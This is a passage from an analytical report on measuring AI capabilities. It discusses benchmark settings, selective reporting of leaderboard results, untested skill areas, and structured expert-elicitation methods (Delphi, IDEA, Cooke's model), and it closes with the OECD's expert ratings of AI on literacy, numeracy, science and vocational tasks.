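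The system used to grade a model's answers also affects its score. In September, Artificial Analysis changed the system that runs programs for SciCode, a scientific coding test, so that slow but correct code would not count as a failure. Two testers using the same questions and settings could therefore give the same model different scores.

Whether test settings make an index too high or too low depends on who is reading it. An index that takes the best result under any settings overstates what an ordinary user gets, while one that forbids tools may understate what AI can do at work. The best remedy is to fix the settings, publish them and report the cost next to the score. Artificial Analysis does most of this. It runs HLE-Diamond without tools, for instance, so its results aren't comparable with the tool-assisted HLE scores that Agarwal and Jain collected from developers.

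Experts can judge which test settings resemble a particular workplace. A labour ministry might want one figure for a cheap assistant and another for an expensive autonomous system. But if a developer has not disclosed the settings behind a score, an expert can only ask for them or rerun the test.

### Private testing and unpublished results

Developers often test several versions of a model before release, then publish only the best result, which is partly luck. Suppose a company enters identical copies of a model, and each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the higher of two ratings will be about 6 points too high, the highest of ten about 15, and the highest of 27 about 20.

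Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. To see what this practice could achieve, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

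LMArena replied that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so they were no evidence of different performance. That is true but doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can choose the higher of two noisy ratings benefits from the noise. The more important dispute is about the size of that benefit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures for its simulation, about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena noted that the simulated gain depended on a spread of ratings that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new users vote.

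LMArena is probably right that luck fades with fresh votes. Its claims that a larger gain has to come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good, are less convincing for an index of general ability. A company that picks the version Arena voters like best may be choosing a more pleasing style, and fresh votes from the same kind of user won't remove that advantage.

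The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic laboratories between January and March 2025, and concluded that only some developers knew they could run them. LMArena says that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants, subject to capacity, but it promised to state this explicitly in future. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena also planned to mark the rating as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes after release. Singh and colleagues wanted a strict limit, such as three variants at a time, and permanent publication of every score. Publishing every score would be more useful to an index builder, who could then see how many variants were tested for each result.

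Selective reporting is also a problem where there is no leaderboard. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe announcements of solved mathematical problems as a numerator without a denominator, because nobody outside the company knows how many problems the AI attempted. They chose 68 unsolved problems in advance, gave five AI systems $300 for each problem, and reported every result. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. Solving even two open problems is impressive, but a reader who knew only about those two would form a very different view of the system's reliability.

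Missing benchmark results can also lead an index to understate capability. Agarwal and Jain found no standardised benchmark results in their eight chosen domains for most of the 12 organisations in India's national programme for building AI models. They warn against treating a missing score as a lack of capability. Some of those organisations may have working models that nobody has tested publicly.

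Expert reviewers can do almost nothing about unpublished results by themselves. They can insist on fixed questions, a fixed budget and full disclosure, or give less weight to scores that come only from developers. But solving the problem requires rules that bind developers, or someone else to run the tests.

### Subjects that few people test

Even perfect scores mislead if they cover only some of what an index claims to measure. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the company's index as primarily text-based and in English, and none of its nine tests is mainly about social interaction, creativity or physical skill. The imbalance is common. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) review about 100 critical studies and note that benchmarks focus too much on text and on one-time tests, which miss how AI systems interact with people and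 other technology.

A made-up example shows the effect on an average. Suppose a system has the following true levels of ability, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Area | True level | Benchmarks available |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 90 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 80 | 2 |
| Social interaction | 40 | 1 |
| Creativity | 50 | 0 |
| Physical skill | 20 | 0 |

If every benchmark measures its area perfectly, the plain average of the ten scores is 79. Weighting the four tested areas equally lowers it to 72.5. The average over all six areas is 60, so equal weighting removes only about a third of the error. The remaining error comes from the two areas with no tests.

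Even poor expert estimates can help a great deal here. Suppose a panel rates both creativity and physical skill 20 points too high, at 70 and 40. The six-area average is then about 67, which is still closer to the truth than the 72.5 that results from leaving both areas out. Leaving an area out is also an estimate, because it assumes that the system is as good there as it is on average elsewhere.

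The example overstates ability because the untested areas are the weak ones, as is usually the case. An index that leaves out tasks AI has already mastered could understate ability instead. A narrow index is misleading only if people read it as a measure of general ability. A software firm choosing a coding model, for example, doesn't need the index to cover dexterity.

### Good scores and useful work

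A system can pass a well-made test and still produce unusable work. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) attributes tests' failures to predict real-world performance partly to inflated scores and partly to test conditions that differ from real ones. The difference in conditions would remain even if every test were clean, current and fully reported.

First Proof's October trial is helpful because it measured both correctness and some of the other things a working mathematician needs. The ten problems came from research fields such as topology and statistics, and all had known solutions of at most 12 pages. Thirty expert reviewers met for two days to grade the anonymised answers for correctness, clarity of writing and credit to earlier work. Seven of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers were correct, but only four had adequate citations. So at most four could have gone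 into a paper without someone first tracing the earlier results. ProofCouncil did better, with nine correct and seven adequately cited, but a third of its answers received negative average marks for exposition.

Scoring only whether the answers were correct would have given 70% and 90%, which are accurate figures but overstate how much finished work the systems had done. But missing citations are much easier to fix than a false proof, so the correct but badly cited answers could still save a mathematician a lot of time. First Proof also tested short, self-contained problems that someone had already chosen and solved, whereas much of a researcher's work is deciding which problems are worth attempting.

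In the trial, every answer from a system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, contained major errors. Reviewers found the system generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025. First Proof concludes that open-weight systems lag by much more in research mathematics than the roughly four months Epoch AI measured across general benchmarks in May.

Expert reviewers can make scores reflect useful work somewhat better by grading what a professional would look for, but using thirty specialists for ten problems is too expensive for an index that needs frequent updates. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark in the Artificial Analysis index, takes a cheaper approach. It assesses whether a software project's maintainer would accept a change, using automated tests and a language model that grades against a rubric. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which only checks whether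 tasks pass their tests, while no open-weight model scored above 28% on FrontierCode. The tasks differ, so the stricter standard may explain only some of that drop. Real maintainers would need to review a sample of the changes to show whether the automated judge applies their standard correctly.

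## How are expert ratings collected and pooled where no test exists?

Where nobody has tested an ability, index builders have to ask experts. They can bring a few together to talk until they agree, or collect many separate answers and combine them with a formula. Most panels do some of both. The result depends on what the experts know, how the question is worded, and how the answers are pooled.

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for collecting and pooling expert judgements. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) traces much of it to nuclear safety, where a 1975 US study of reactors found large differences between experts. Colson and Cooke consider it best suited to quantities that could be measured in theory but not in practice, such as how toxic a new substance is to humans. Many gaps in AI testing are similar. For example, someone could build a robot to dress frail patients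 and count its failures, but not in time for a ministry that needs an answer this year.

### Discussion or arithmetic

Baret, Révai and colleagues, describing how the OECD's project on AI and skills developed its methods, divide expert elicitation into two families. In the behavioural family, a small group discusses the question, usually with a facilitator, and tries to reach a shared judgement. This suits complicated questions and experts from different disciplines, because the facilitator can clear up misunderstandings and people can defer to whoever knows most. However, the group can also defer to its most talkative members.

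In mathematical methods, experts answer alone and an analyst combines the answers, often as a plain average. The simplest version is a one-off survey, which works for long questionnaires and large panels. Random errors partly cancel, but an expert who misreads a question never learns of the mistake.

The OECD's 2016 pilot used an almost purely behavioural approach, in which 11 computer scientists met for two days. This was expensive and left the experts little time to think on their own about the more than 100 test questions. The project's later studies mostly used a mixed approach based on the Delphi method.

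### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts first answer a questionnaire alone and anonymously. A facilitator then sends everyone a summary of the group's answers, often with the reasons behind them, and the experts answer again. The rounds continue until the answers settle or the organisers run out of time. Anonymity is meant to stop experts from giving an opinion more weight because of who holds it.

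The method also works with large panels. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 risks over three rounds, seeing one another's ratings and reasons between rounds. They warn that the averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", which is equally true of ratings of AI capabilities.

The OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* describes a modified version from 2021. Eleven experts had a week to read 113 literacy and numeracy questions and two weeks to rate them online. Ten days later they met online for four hours to discuss the questions they had disagreed on most. Each had a handout showing their own ratings next to the group averages. After the meeting, they could reopen the survey and change their ratings.

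Baret and colleagues report that experts often explained during discussion meetings how they would change a rating, but none went back to the survey to enter the change. The published numbers therefore reflect what the experts thought before the discussion, and the project had to describe their later views in words. Having everyone rate the disputed questions again before leaving the meeting might have been better.

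### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate) always includes a second round of estimates and doesn't aim for consensus. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 experts with varied backgrounds in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. Each expert investigates the question and makes a private estimate. The group then sees all the estimates under codenames and discusses why they differ. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and an analyst averages the second-round estimates.

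To estimate a quantity under the protocol, each expert gives four answers in a set order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, the best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. Suppose experts are estimating how many times out of 100 a robot would succeed in putting a dressing gown on a patient. One expert answers 10, 40 and 20, with 60% confidence. Another may have given limits with 90% confidence, so the analyst converts all the intervals to the same level, often 80%, by stretching or shrinking them around the best guess. For the first expert, the distance from the best guess to each limit is multiplied by 80/60, and the interval becomes roughly 7 to 47.

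Hemming and colleagues give an example in which experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the first estimates were 0.5 or lower, but the other was high enough to raise the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14. Taking the median of the first estimates would have reduced the outlier's effect, but it wouldn't have explained why the outlier was there.

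Some researchers use IDEA to connect AI benchmarks with real-world harm. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts estimated how the factors behind cyberattacks would change if AI could do particular benchmark tasks. One model of ransomware attacks had ten factors and five tasks, so each expert had to supply 50 estimates with intervals and reasons, whereas Hemming and colleagues advise at most 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work.

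### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and the usual form of IDEA give all experts equal weight. The classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed in 1988, gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers.

The experts answer the target questions, which the study is about, and calibration questions from the same field. The analysts know the answers to the calibration questions, or will soon, but the experts don't. For every question, each expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time.

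The analysts then score each expert on accuracy. With ten calibration questions, an expert whose ranges are well calibrated should miss about one. The chance that such an expert misses three or more is only 7%, four or more about 1%, and five or more about 0.2%. The accuracy score is a probability of this kind, so it falls quickly as the misses add up.

An expert could avoid misses by giving very wide ranges, so the analysts also use an information score that rewards narrow ones. They multiply this score by the accuracy score. Information scores typically vary about threefold between experts, while accuracy scores vary by factors of thousands or more, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor accuracy. Experts below an accuracy cutoff get no weight, and the others are weighted by their combined scores.

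Colson and Cooke describe a study of the damage that invasive species do in the Great Lakes. Nine specialists answered 13 calibration questions, for example about the weight of fish landed commercially in 2006, which official reports later gave. Only two specialists received any weight, about 0.65 and 0.35. Their weighted combination scored 0.928 for accuracy, against 0.044 for an equal-weight combination of all nine. The two combinations gave similar median estimates of the damage and differed mainly in their uncertainty ranges, which were about a third wider under equal weights.

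The 0.928 is inflated because the same 13 questions were used to set the weights. In a fairer check, which set the weights on some of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies. None of those studies could check the target questions themselves, because nobody had observed the answers. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) added Cooke's weights to an IDEA study and concluded that they can help but don't guarantee an improvement. Equal weighting is hard to beat when a panel is diverse, because individual errors tend to cancel. Most of the benefit comes from the first 5 to 12 people.

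Good calibration questions for AI are easy to find in areas other than the one being rated. A panel could predict how a named model will score on a coding benchmark next month, but an expert who is good at that may know little about robot hands. Questions about the next robotics competition would be more relevant. The OECD pooled its experts' ratings without performance weights. Baret and colleagues note that valid weights are hard to obtain and that weighting may alienate experts. The second concern seems plausible, since an expert could give up a day to take part and receive a weight of zero.

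Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' rankings of one another matched experience and publications but not accuracy. Using such rankings to decide whose opinion should count most would be simpler, but it may not give the most weight to the most accurate experts.

### What the question has to fix

Two roboticists who agree on every fact could still disagree about whether AI can unload a dishwasher, because one may be thinking of a laboratory robot with a familiar rack of plates and the other of a robot that has to work in any kitchen. A rating question therefore has to specify at least five things.

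- **Which technology counts.** The OECD told its experts to consider "current" techniques, meaning those already described in the literature, and to leave out anything that needed new research.
- **One system or several.** The OECD asked for a single system per subject, but some experts imagined a separate one for each type of numeracy question, such as reading tables. According to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023), those who thought of narrow systems generally gave higher ratings. Later instructions included example questions and asked experts to describe their imagined system before rating it.
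- **How much adaptation is allowed.** The first instructions allowed a team one year and USD 1 million to prepare a system for the test. Experts thought this was too little by commercial standards, so the OECD relaxed it.
- **The date.** The year of preparation caused trouble here too. When four specialists in mathematical reasoning rated the numeracy test in 2022, some counted the progress they expected during that year and others rated AI as it stood.
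- **What counts as success.** One numeracy question asked people to count bottles in a picture. The arithmetic was easy for machines, but packaging hid many of the bottles, and the experts gave this question their lowest rating. Whether that is a failure of numeracy depends on what the index is supposed to measure.

A better dishwasher question might be, "In how many of 100 unfamiliar kitchens would the best single robot on sale today, with no extra training, unload a full dishwasher within 15 minutes without breaking anything?" The wording is clumsy, but two roboticists who gave different answers would at least disagree about what robots can do rather than what the question means. Questions can only be made so detailed, because experts who face a long questionnaire won't read pages of instructions first.

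### Yes, Maybe, No or a percentage

In the 2016 pilot, experts answered Yes, No or Maybe to whether AI could solve each question. Some used "Maybe" when they had no idea, and others when they meant a hesitant Yes. An analyst can't tell these uses apart afterwards, and how the analyst counts them can change the result. Suppose five experts answer Yes, Yes, Maybe, Maybe and No. The question counts as solvable by two votes to one if the analyst drops the Maybes, but not if more than half the panel must answer Yes.

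In the follow-up study, experts rated their confidence that AI could carry out the task as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% or "Don't know". This is a clear improvement because it separates a hesitant Yes (75%) from ignorance ("Don't know"). But the 50% option was still labelled "Maybe", and the OECD still had to calculate some results without the "Maybe" answers and others with each "Maybe" counted as half a Yes.

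A percentage can also mean two things. An expert who answers 50% may be unsure whether AI can do the task at all, or may be certain that it succeeds about half the time. The second case is common with today's systems, which often get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. In the IDEA format, experts avoid this ambiguity by giving the success rate and their confidence separately.

### From five ratings to one

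Suppose five experts rate one question at 100%, 100%, 75%, 0% and 0%. The table shows the results of four pooling rules, both with these ratings and with the third expert's rating lowered to 25%. Ratings above 50% count as Yes.

| Pooling rule | Third expert says 75% | Third expert says 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Yes | No |
| Two-thirds majority | No verdict | No verdict |
| Mean | 55% | 45% |
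| Median | 75% | 25% |

The majority verdict flips because one person moved from fairly hopeful to fairly doubtful, while the mean falls by only ten points. But a mean of 55% makes a split panel look mildly optimistic. The median is a popular way to limit the influence of outliers, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses it to summarise first-round estimates. In a split panel, though, it depends on the person in the middle. The two-thirds rule is the most cautious, but it would leave out the questions on which experts disagree, and those may be where AI is changing fastest.

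These differences grow when an analyst combines the ratings for a whole test. If all ten questions received the first set of ratings, the share AI can solve would be 100% by the majority rule and 55% by the mean. If the third expert became doubtful on every question, the majority figure would drop to zero and the mean to 45%.

Neither figure is a test score. The mean is the experts' average confidence, as the OECD acknowledges, and a system they are 55% confident in could solve every question or none. The majority figure resembles a human score mostly in its units. The OECD regards the two as comparable because both are shares of questions, but a person's score counts correct answers, while the majority figure counts questions that most experts think a system could answer, even though that system may not exist. It also leaves out questions without a majority.

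An index should therefore label such figures as expert estimates and publish the spread of ratings next to them. A reader who sees two 100s and two zeros will know that 55% isn't a consensus.

### Biases and partial remedies

People in a group tend to drift towards the views of the majority or of a forceful colleague. Private first ratings record what each expert thought before hearing the others, and a private second round lets experts keep those ratings if the discussion did not persuade them. Even without a meeting, an expert who sees the group average may move towards it only because it is the average. Circulating the experts' reasons along with the average gives each of them a better basis for revising a rating.

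Anchoring means staying too close to the first number that comes to mind or that someone else supplies. To reduce it, experts using IDEA give their lowest and highest values before their best guess, and Hemming and colleagues advise withholding background data until after the first round. AI panels find this advice hard to follow. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of an expert workshop, warns that experts struggle to make informed judgements without earlier data, and in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* experts receive the capability indicators at the start. An expert who has just read that a model scored 90% on a related benchmark will probably guess high. Showing experts several results that point in different directions should anchor them less than showing them one.

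Overconfidence is very common among experts. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, only 87 of about 320 established experts had accuracy scores above 0.05, a conventional threshold for rejecting a statistical claim. Letting experts choose their own confidence level reduces overconfidence, and Cooke's method gives overconfident experts less weight. A Yes or No answer hides overconfidence because it doesn't show how sure the expert was.

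Experts also rate questions outside their own specialty, because Baret and colleagues found that too many questions needed several fields of AI at once to give each expert only those in their own field. A specialist in language may not have heard about recent progress in computer vision and may underestimate AI's ability to answer a question with a diagram. The OECD let experts share references during and after the rating. It also offered a "Don't know" option, but this helps only experts who realise that they have missed something.

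The hardest bias to correct comes from who agrees to serve. For its 2022 study of school science questions, the OECD approached 170 experienced computer scientists and 19 graduate students. Only 33 people finished the survey, and 15 of them were students. The existing panel had recommended 119 of the 170, which makes it more likely that the newcomers shared its outlook. Offering money helped, as more than half of the experts offered €800 completed the survey, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship of a report. Many people in industry were uncomfortable about taking part because of business secrecy, so a panel may lack those who know most about unreleased systems.

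Because of these difficulties, some researchers have tried using language models in place of experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's but were too positive. Simulated panels cost little and don't lose members, but ten copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so averaging their ratings removes much less error than averaging those of ten people.

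Members of human panels may also have a stake in the answer. Saeri and colleagues say that some of their panellists may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI, and argue that anonymous, pooled answers limit any individual's influence. That argument is reasonable for one person with an unusual interest, but pooling doesn't help if most of the panel has the same reason to rate AI highly, such as research funding that depends on visible progress. Organisers could publish the average rating for each type of employer, which would show a shared bias without revealing anyone's answers.

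## How far do experts agree about what AI can do?

Experts agree fairly well on tasks that are clearly easy or clearly too hard for current AI, and on subjects that many researchers study, such as reading. They agree much less on subjects with little research, and when they have to imagine the system they are rating. The most complete evidence comes from the OECD's studies between 2016 and 2022, which used questions and tasks from tests for adults, school students and people qualifying for skilled occupations.

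### Literacy ratings in 2016 and 2021

The OECD began with its Survey of Adult Skills, known as PIAAC. The survey has 57 literacy questions, about texts such as job postings and e-mails, and 56 numeracy questions, many of which include tables, graphs or maps. It rates the difficulty of questions and the skill of people on the same scale, from below Level 1 to Level 5. Someone in the middle of Level 2 gets about two-thirds of the Level 2 questions right.

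In May 2016, 11 computer scientists rated whether AI could answer each question if given a year of preparation costing USD 1 million. In December 2021, a second panel of 11, including six from the first, rated the same questions on the same terms, imagining a single system for each subject.

According to the majority of experts, AI could answer 55% of the literacy questions in 2016 and 80% in 2021. The OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021* attributes the rise to large language models introduced since 2018. Among the six experts who took part both times, the figure rose even more, from 48% to 85%, which suggests that the overall rise was not just the result of a more optimistic panel in 2021.

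The 2021 result put AI roughly on par with an adult at Level 3, and 54% of adults in the participating OECD countries score below that level. But the experts agreed only moderately. The OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* reports that individual experts' averages ranged from 46% to 100%. On 48 of the 57 questions, at least two-thirds of the experts who gave a definite answer agreed. When the OECD gave hesitant answers less weight, the number of such questions fell to 30.

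The table compares the rounds that used educational tests. The spread is the standard deviation of the experts' individual averages, in percentage points. For literacy and science, the OECD gives only a range. The last column gives the share of questions on which at least a fifth of the ratings were uncertain, meaning "Maybe", "Don't know" or, on the continuous scale used for science, 40% to 60%.

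| Round | Experts | Pooled rating of AI | Spread | Questions with many uncertain ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy 2016 | 11 | 55% of questions | 14.5 to 17.3 | about 40% |
| Literacy 2021 | 11 | 80% of questions | 14.5 to 17.3 | about 40% |
| Numeracy 2016 | 11 | roughly 80% of questions | 22.3 | about half |
| Numeracy 2021 | 11 | about two-thirds of questions (with 2022) | 35.1 | 18% |
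| Numeracy 2022 | 4 | about two-thirds of questions (with 2021) | 24.0 | 39% to 54% |
| Science 2022, existing panel | 12 | 56% to 78% confidence, by difficulty | 14.5 to 17.3 | 39% to 54% |
| Science 2022, new experts | 33 | 45% to 73% confidence, by difficulty | 14.5 to 17.3 | 39% to 54% |

### The fall in numeracy

Although AI did not become worse at arithmetic between 2016 and 2021–22, the majority figure for numeracy fell by 14 percentage points over that period, and by 35 points on questions at Level 4 and above.

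The fall came from a split in the panel. Five experts rated AI negatively on almost every question, and four gave mostly positive ratings. The OECD's chapter on methods counts four pessimists and four optimists among the original 11 experts, so the fifth pessimist may be one of the four specialists who joined in 2022. The two groups were so close in size that a single vote usually decided the result on the harder questions. Two-thirds of the experts agreed on only 18 of the 56 questions, and on only three when hesitant answers counted for less.

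Averaging the ratings instead of counting votes also shows a fall, but it is smaller on the harder questions, where the split panel's averages were close to 50%.

The six experts who rated numeracy in both years show how fragile the trend was. These are their average ratings, leaving out "Maybe" answers:

| Expert | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ken Forbus | 51% | 98% |
| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% |
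| Art Graesser | 21% | 59% |
| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% |
| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% |
| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% |

Rus explained that the drop came from imagining a much more general system in 2021, not from a lower opinion of the technology. The other five experts' average rose from 56% to 80%. Even with Rus included, a majority vote among the six shows AI improving at every level of difficulty, for example from 54% to 93% of the Level 3 questions. Whether the test shows progress or decline over this period therefore depends on whose ratings the analyst counts. The OECD concluded that it could not determine the change in numeracy.

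The experts also became more certain as they came to disagree more. In 2016, about half of the numeracy questions drew three or more uncertain answers, compared with 18% in the follow-up. The average majority among experts who gave a definite answer fell from 74% to 62%. One explanation the OECD offers is that there was little research on AI and mathematics in 2016, so the experts were unsure but had little to disagree about, while by 2021 there was more evidence that they could interpret differently. Whatever the reason, an index builder can't treat confident ratings as a sign that the experts agree.

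### What the experts were disagreeing about

One disputed numeracy question shows a salesperson's logbook of work trips. To work out the expenses for the last trip, the test taker multiplies the miles by a rate and adds a fixed daily amount. Some experts rated AI highly because a question-answering system trained on enough similar tables could do this. Others accepted that this might work for the logbook but gave a low rating because they had in mind a single system that could handle every numeracy question, and nobody had built one.

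The discussion produced three designs for such a system, and experts' ratings largely followed the design they had in mind:

- An optimist proposed a program that recognises the type of question and passes it to a specialised system trained on that type. This was feasible in 2021, but small changes to the questions could break it.
- An expert with middling ratings proposed separate components for language, images, analogies and problem solving.
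- Some of the pessimists wanted a single system that learned from many kinds of task and data together, which researchers were still developing.

The experts disagreed in the same way about literacy, but less. Some thought AI could find many answers by matching the wording of the question to a passage in the text, while others thought that passing the whole test, and similar tests, required a grasp of meaning. The panel divided evenly on several literacy questions with graphs, including one that asked which two countries in a bar chart fell within a certain range. The numeracy test has many more graphs, pictures and maps, so it had more questions on which these two views could lead to different ratings.

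The experts' unfamiliarity with AI work on numeracy tasks made this worse. For literacy, they could reason from systems already in use and from benchmarks such as SQuAD, which contain similar questions. AI research on mathematics mostly concerned proving theorems and solving word problems, neither of which much resembles a task like interpreting an expenses log. The original 11 experts thought that few people had tried to solve the numeracy questions with AI, not that these questions were inherently harder for machines than the literacy ones, so they had to guess what would happen if someone tried.

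### Clearer instructions

In September 2022 the OECD had four specialists in mathematical reasoning rate the numeracy questions again, using revised instructions. The new version included example questions and a request to describe one system first, and it set the imaginary budget to match that of a major commercial AI project. The experts could also assume that someone had converted awkward response formats, such as clicking on an answer, into a form a machine could handle.

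In discussion, all four experts found the scope clear, and the variety of questions no longer bothered them. They agreed that AI could not yet pass the numeracy test but soon would.

The four experts' numbers still differed widely. One expert was very negative, one was mostly positive and two were in between. Their remaining dispute was over how much progress to count on during the year of preparation. Mathematical AI had just advanced quickly, with new systems such as Google's Minerva, and three of the experts counted on further progress that year, while the most negative one did not.

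The spread of the experts' averages fell from 35.1 to 24.0 points, still slightly wider than in 2016. This drop is hard to attribute to the instructions alone, because the four specialists were different people with more relevant knowledge. The pooled ratings barely changed, differing by at most 12 points on the Level 2 questions and only slightly elsewhere.

The OECD describes this outcome as quantitative disagreement with qualitative agreement, and recommends shorter time frames in the instructions, which would remove the ambiguity about the year of development. But experts also agree more easily in words than in numbers. An expert who would say 20% and one who would say 80% can both accept that AI is close to solving a test. The makers of an indicator have to publish a number or a level, so they need to know which one the experts' shared description implies.

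### A larger panel for school science

If disagreement came mostly from random differences between people, a bigger panel might give a steadier answer. The OECD tried this in 2022 with 20 published science questions from PISA, its test of 15-year-olds. Twelve experts from its existing panel rated how confident they were that AI could answer each question, and discussed the questions. Then 33 new experts rated the same questions in the same way online, with a month to finish and no contact with one another.

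| Difficulty | Existing panel | New experts |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 78% | 73% |
| Levels 3 and 4 | 62% | 53% |
| Levels 5 and 6 | 56% | 45% |

The two groups agreed on the order of difficulty and gave similar ratings. Individual opinions varied to a similar degree in both groups. The OECD concluded that adding more experts had not improved the results.

A larger panel makes the average more precise, but it wouldn't be expected to reduce the variation between individuals. If individual averages have a standard deviation of about 16 points, the panel's average has a standard error of roughly 4.6 points with 12 people and 2.8 with 33. This modest gain applies only to random errors, not to a misreading that most of the panel shares. The newcomers' averages were also 5 to 11 points lower at every level, and on the hardest questions they were below 50% while the other group's were above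 it. An index that counted anything above 50% as a success would have produced different results for the two panels.

The stronger argument against large panels is that experts are hard to recruit. Of the 189 people the OECD contacted, 63 expressed interest and 33 completed the survey. Only about one in ten of the experienced scientists completed it. Paying them seemed to help, but each offer went to only 11 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

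Giving each expert only some of the questions would shorten the survey, but Baret and colleagues point out that estimating the missing ratings requires an even larger sample. The OECD had hoped to collect ratings every two to five years, but decided that repeating a large survey that often would be very difficult, if possible at all. It went back to small groups of experts who already knew the project, though even this took more time and money than it had expected.

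### Nurses, cosmetologists and metalworkers

School questions leave out most of what people do at work. In July 2022 the OECD therefore asked 12 experts to rate 13 tasks from German and US vocational examinations. The tasks covered nursing, dental assistance, cosmetology, metalwork, product design and office management. The experts could now assume any amount of development work, provided that it used established techniques. For each task, they rated how confident they were that AI or a robot could do all of it, then marked which steps it could do by itself. They had a week to complete the survey, and a week later they met online for three hours.

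*Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* (Kalamova) reports that experts' average confidence that AI could do a task ranged from 10% to 92%. It was high for the dental assistant's written questions, which mostly required retrieving information, and low for tasks needing precise handwork or advanced reasoning. At least seven of the 12 experts agreed on nine tasks, judging four feasible for AI and five not. Kalamova calls this a full consensus, although up to five experts may not have shared the verdict. The other four tasks, which came from product design, metalwork, cosmetology and office work, had no such majority.

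The experts' individual averages looked closer than this suggests. They ran from 30% for Hernández-Orallo to 73% for the roboticist Guillaume Avrin, with the other ten experts between 40% and 60%. But the set included some tasks nearly everyone thought were easy for AI and others nearly everyone thought were too hard, which pulled the averages towards the middle. Two experts could also both average 50% while disagreeing on every disputed task.

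The wording of the tasks may have influenced the ratings too. On average, the experts were 35% confident that a machine could give a manicure, which the OECD described briefly, and 19% confident that it could give a chemical perm, which the OECD described at length. A short description can hide difficulties, but a manicure may also be easier and safer than working on someone's head. Kalamova could not separate these explanations. Giving half the panel a short description of a task and the other half a long description of the same task would separate them.

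Missing details were a more obvious problem. One task required a 3D computer model of a part but didn't say whether it was for a cup or a car. The perm task didn't specify the type of hair, which affects how long the chemicals stay on. Some experts were unfamiliar with metalwork or cosmetology. Some searched the internet to find out what the work involved, while others made assumptions, which could differ between experts.

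The experts found the lists of steps helpful. Most thought AI could look up technical terms, check grammar and select the right materials. Very few thought it could turn knowledge into a product design, talk with patients or place rods correctly in a client's hair. They also warned that errors build up over a sequence of steps. An expert could therefore be optimistic about every step and still doubt that AI could do the whole job. For example, if errors are independent, a robot that completes each of ten steps 95% of the time would finish the job only about 60% of the time.

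### Rating separate capabilities

After the July discussion, the OECD thought the experts agreed more about the capabilities a task needs than about the task itself. In September 2022 it tested this on nine of the 13 tasks. It selected the few most relevant capabilities for each task from a list of 18 by the consulting firm McKinsey, which included dexterity, planning and social sensing. The experts rated current AI on each capability from 1 to 3, then used the same scale to rate the level a person would need for the task.

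Kalamova scored each task by calculating the share of its capabilities on which an expert rated AI at or above the human requirement, then averaging the shares across experts. If an expert judged that AI met the requirement for three of four capabilities, that expert's score would be 75%. This method counts all capabilities equally, which is a serious weakness for physical work. A robot that understands speech, plans its work and finds its way around a ward would get 75% on a nursing task even if it lacked the dexterity to touch the patient safely.

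Overall, the experts doubted that AI met the job requirements in any of the broad capabilities. They were least negative about understanding language, recognising known patterns and moving around, and most negative about social and emotional skills. Some of these results came from only one or two tasks. Some tasks scored much the same as in the July study, but others scored differently.

Splitting tasks into capabilities created new sources of disagreement. The scale for generating language used the results of a web crawl as an example, although web crawling is closer to information retrieval. Several scales had "human-like" as their top level but didn't specify which humans or how skilled they were. Experts weren't sure whether to rate AI's dexterity in general or only the dexterity the task required. Many answered "Don't know" when asked about AI's current level.

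They recommended at least five levels per capability, with clear thresholds and concrete examples. Kalamova concluded that the project should define each level by example tasks, much as the O*NET occupational database does. This seems a better remedy than longer instructions, because two experts can compare a system with the same example even if they define dexterity differently.

### Surveys since 2025

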